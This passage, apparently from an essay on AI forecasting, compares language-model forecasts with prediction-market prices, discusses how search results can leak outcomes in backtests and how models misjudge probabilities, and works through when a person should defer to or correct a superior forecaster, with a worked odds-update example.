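| Questions | AI system | Market | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from a busy prediction market | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

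On the larger set, the best mixture gave about two thirds of the weight to the market's forecasts and one third to the AI system's. Each could therefore be used to improve the other. Judging by the scores, the two forecasts typically differed by about 20 points.

On the smaller set, adding the market price made the AI system's score slightly worse. The system appears to have had the price already, so this result may not show that its forecasts were efficient. Elsewhere in the report, the system scores 0.075 on these questions when given the price and 0.085 without it.

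The events in both sets had already happened, so searches could have revealed some outcomes. The report estimates that this affected under 2% of search results and finds little effect on ForecastBench scores. Later evidence from Tao, Li and Fan (2026) suggests more caution. In *ForecastGym*, they repeated searches after events had happened and told the search services to leave out later pages. Depending on the service, the results still nearly revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions.

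To avoid this, Tao and colleagues saved search results while 150 market questions from September 2026 were still open, and later gave them to language models. The market price just before the events scored 0.176 on the 144 questions with a settled outcome, and the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244. Even a mixture that gave most of the weight to the market did worse than the market alone. The models' forecasts were therefore far from efficient, and they didn't seem to add anything to the market price.

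Some of their errors were easy to foresee. When Claude Sonnet 5 gave an event a chance of about 5%, it happened 38% of the time, so anyone who knew this could have improved its later forecasts of about 5% by raising them. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Every model had read about the limits, but three still put the chance between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%.

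When the models did much worse than the market, the main cause was usually missing information. Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap in these cases to public information the models never received as to information they misread. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales forecasts of at most 46,000 copies. The market gave a 99% chance of sales above 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Better reasoning about the same search results probably wouldn't have closed that gap.

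The two studies don't settle whether AI systems can add to market prices in general. AIA Forecaster chose its own searches and combined ten forecasts, while Tao and colleagues used a simpler method and many sports questions. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that mixing AI forecasts with market prices helped on a narrow type of question, whether a company would mention a given word when presenting its results. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that the sizes of AI and market errors were only weakly to moderately correlated (0.19 to 0.41), and that AI systems did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%. A mixture could therefore help, but these findings don't guarantee that it will.

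### When to defer to a better forecaster

Bostrom argued that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's beliefs "whenever feasible" because they are more likely to be true than ours (*Principle of epistemic deference*).

The principle follows if the superintelligence is efficient relative to us. Once it gives a probability of 70%, everything we know supports 70% too. If it is only better on average, the principle is still a good rule for questions where we have no reason to expect a mistake. But by following it, the person in the example would have accepted the machine's 99% on the 50 questions where they knew better, and a Go expert would trust KataGo's 99% when its ring of stones was about to be captured.

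Another commenter on Arbital doubts that the threshold of being better than people in every way matters much, since a machine could be enormously valuable or dangerous without reaching it. But the commenter accepts that the threshold affects how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. In forecasting, it determines whether people can still contribute anything.

People don't always contribute well when they forecast with a model. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting (2026)* describes a pilot study in which 14 teams of three forecast with help from a language model. Most participants either adopted the model's answer or used it to confirm their own guess. A minority who reasoned back and forth with the model matched or beat the market. The researcher sorted people into these groups afterwards, so the successful ones may have been better forecasters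 to begin with.

Someone who wants to correct a superior forecaster should first ask whether it already has their information. The uncle's knowledge of Super Mario fails this test, but a private conversation may pass it. Suppose a machine gives the bill a 70% chance of passing on Friday, and a member has privately told the political analyst that he will vote against it. If she judges that she would be four times as likely to hear this when the bill is going to fail as when it is going to pass, she should divide the odds by four:

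$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{1}{4}\approx 0.58,$$

which is a probability of about 37%. She should adjust less if the machine could have guessed the member's vote from his record, because its 70% would then already allow for most of what she learned.

If possible, she should tell the machine what she heard, since it can probably judge better than she can how much one vote matters. If it stays at 70%, it may have already expected that vote. She would then need a reason to distrust it on this kind of question, such as a record of similar mistakes, before lowering the estimate herself.
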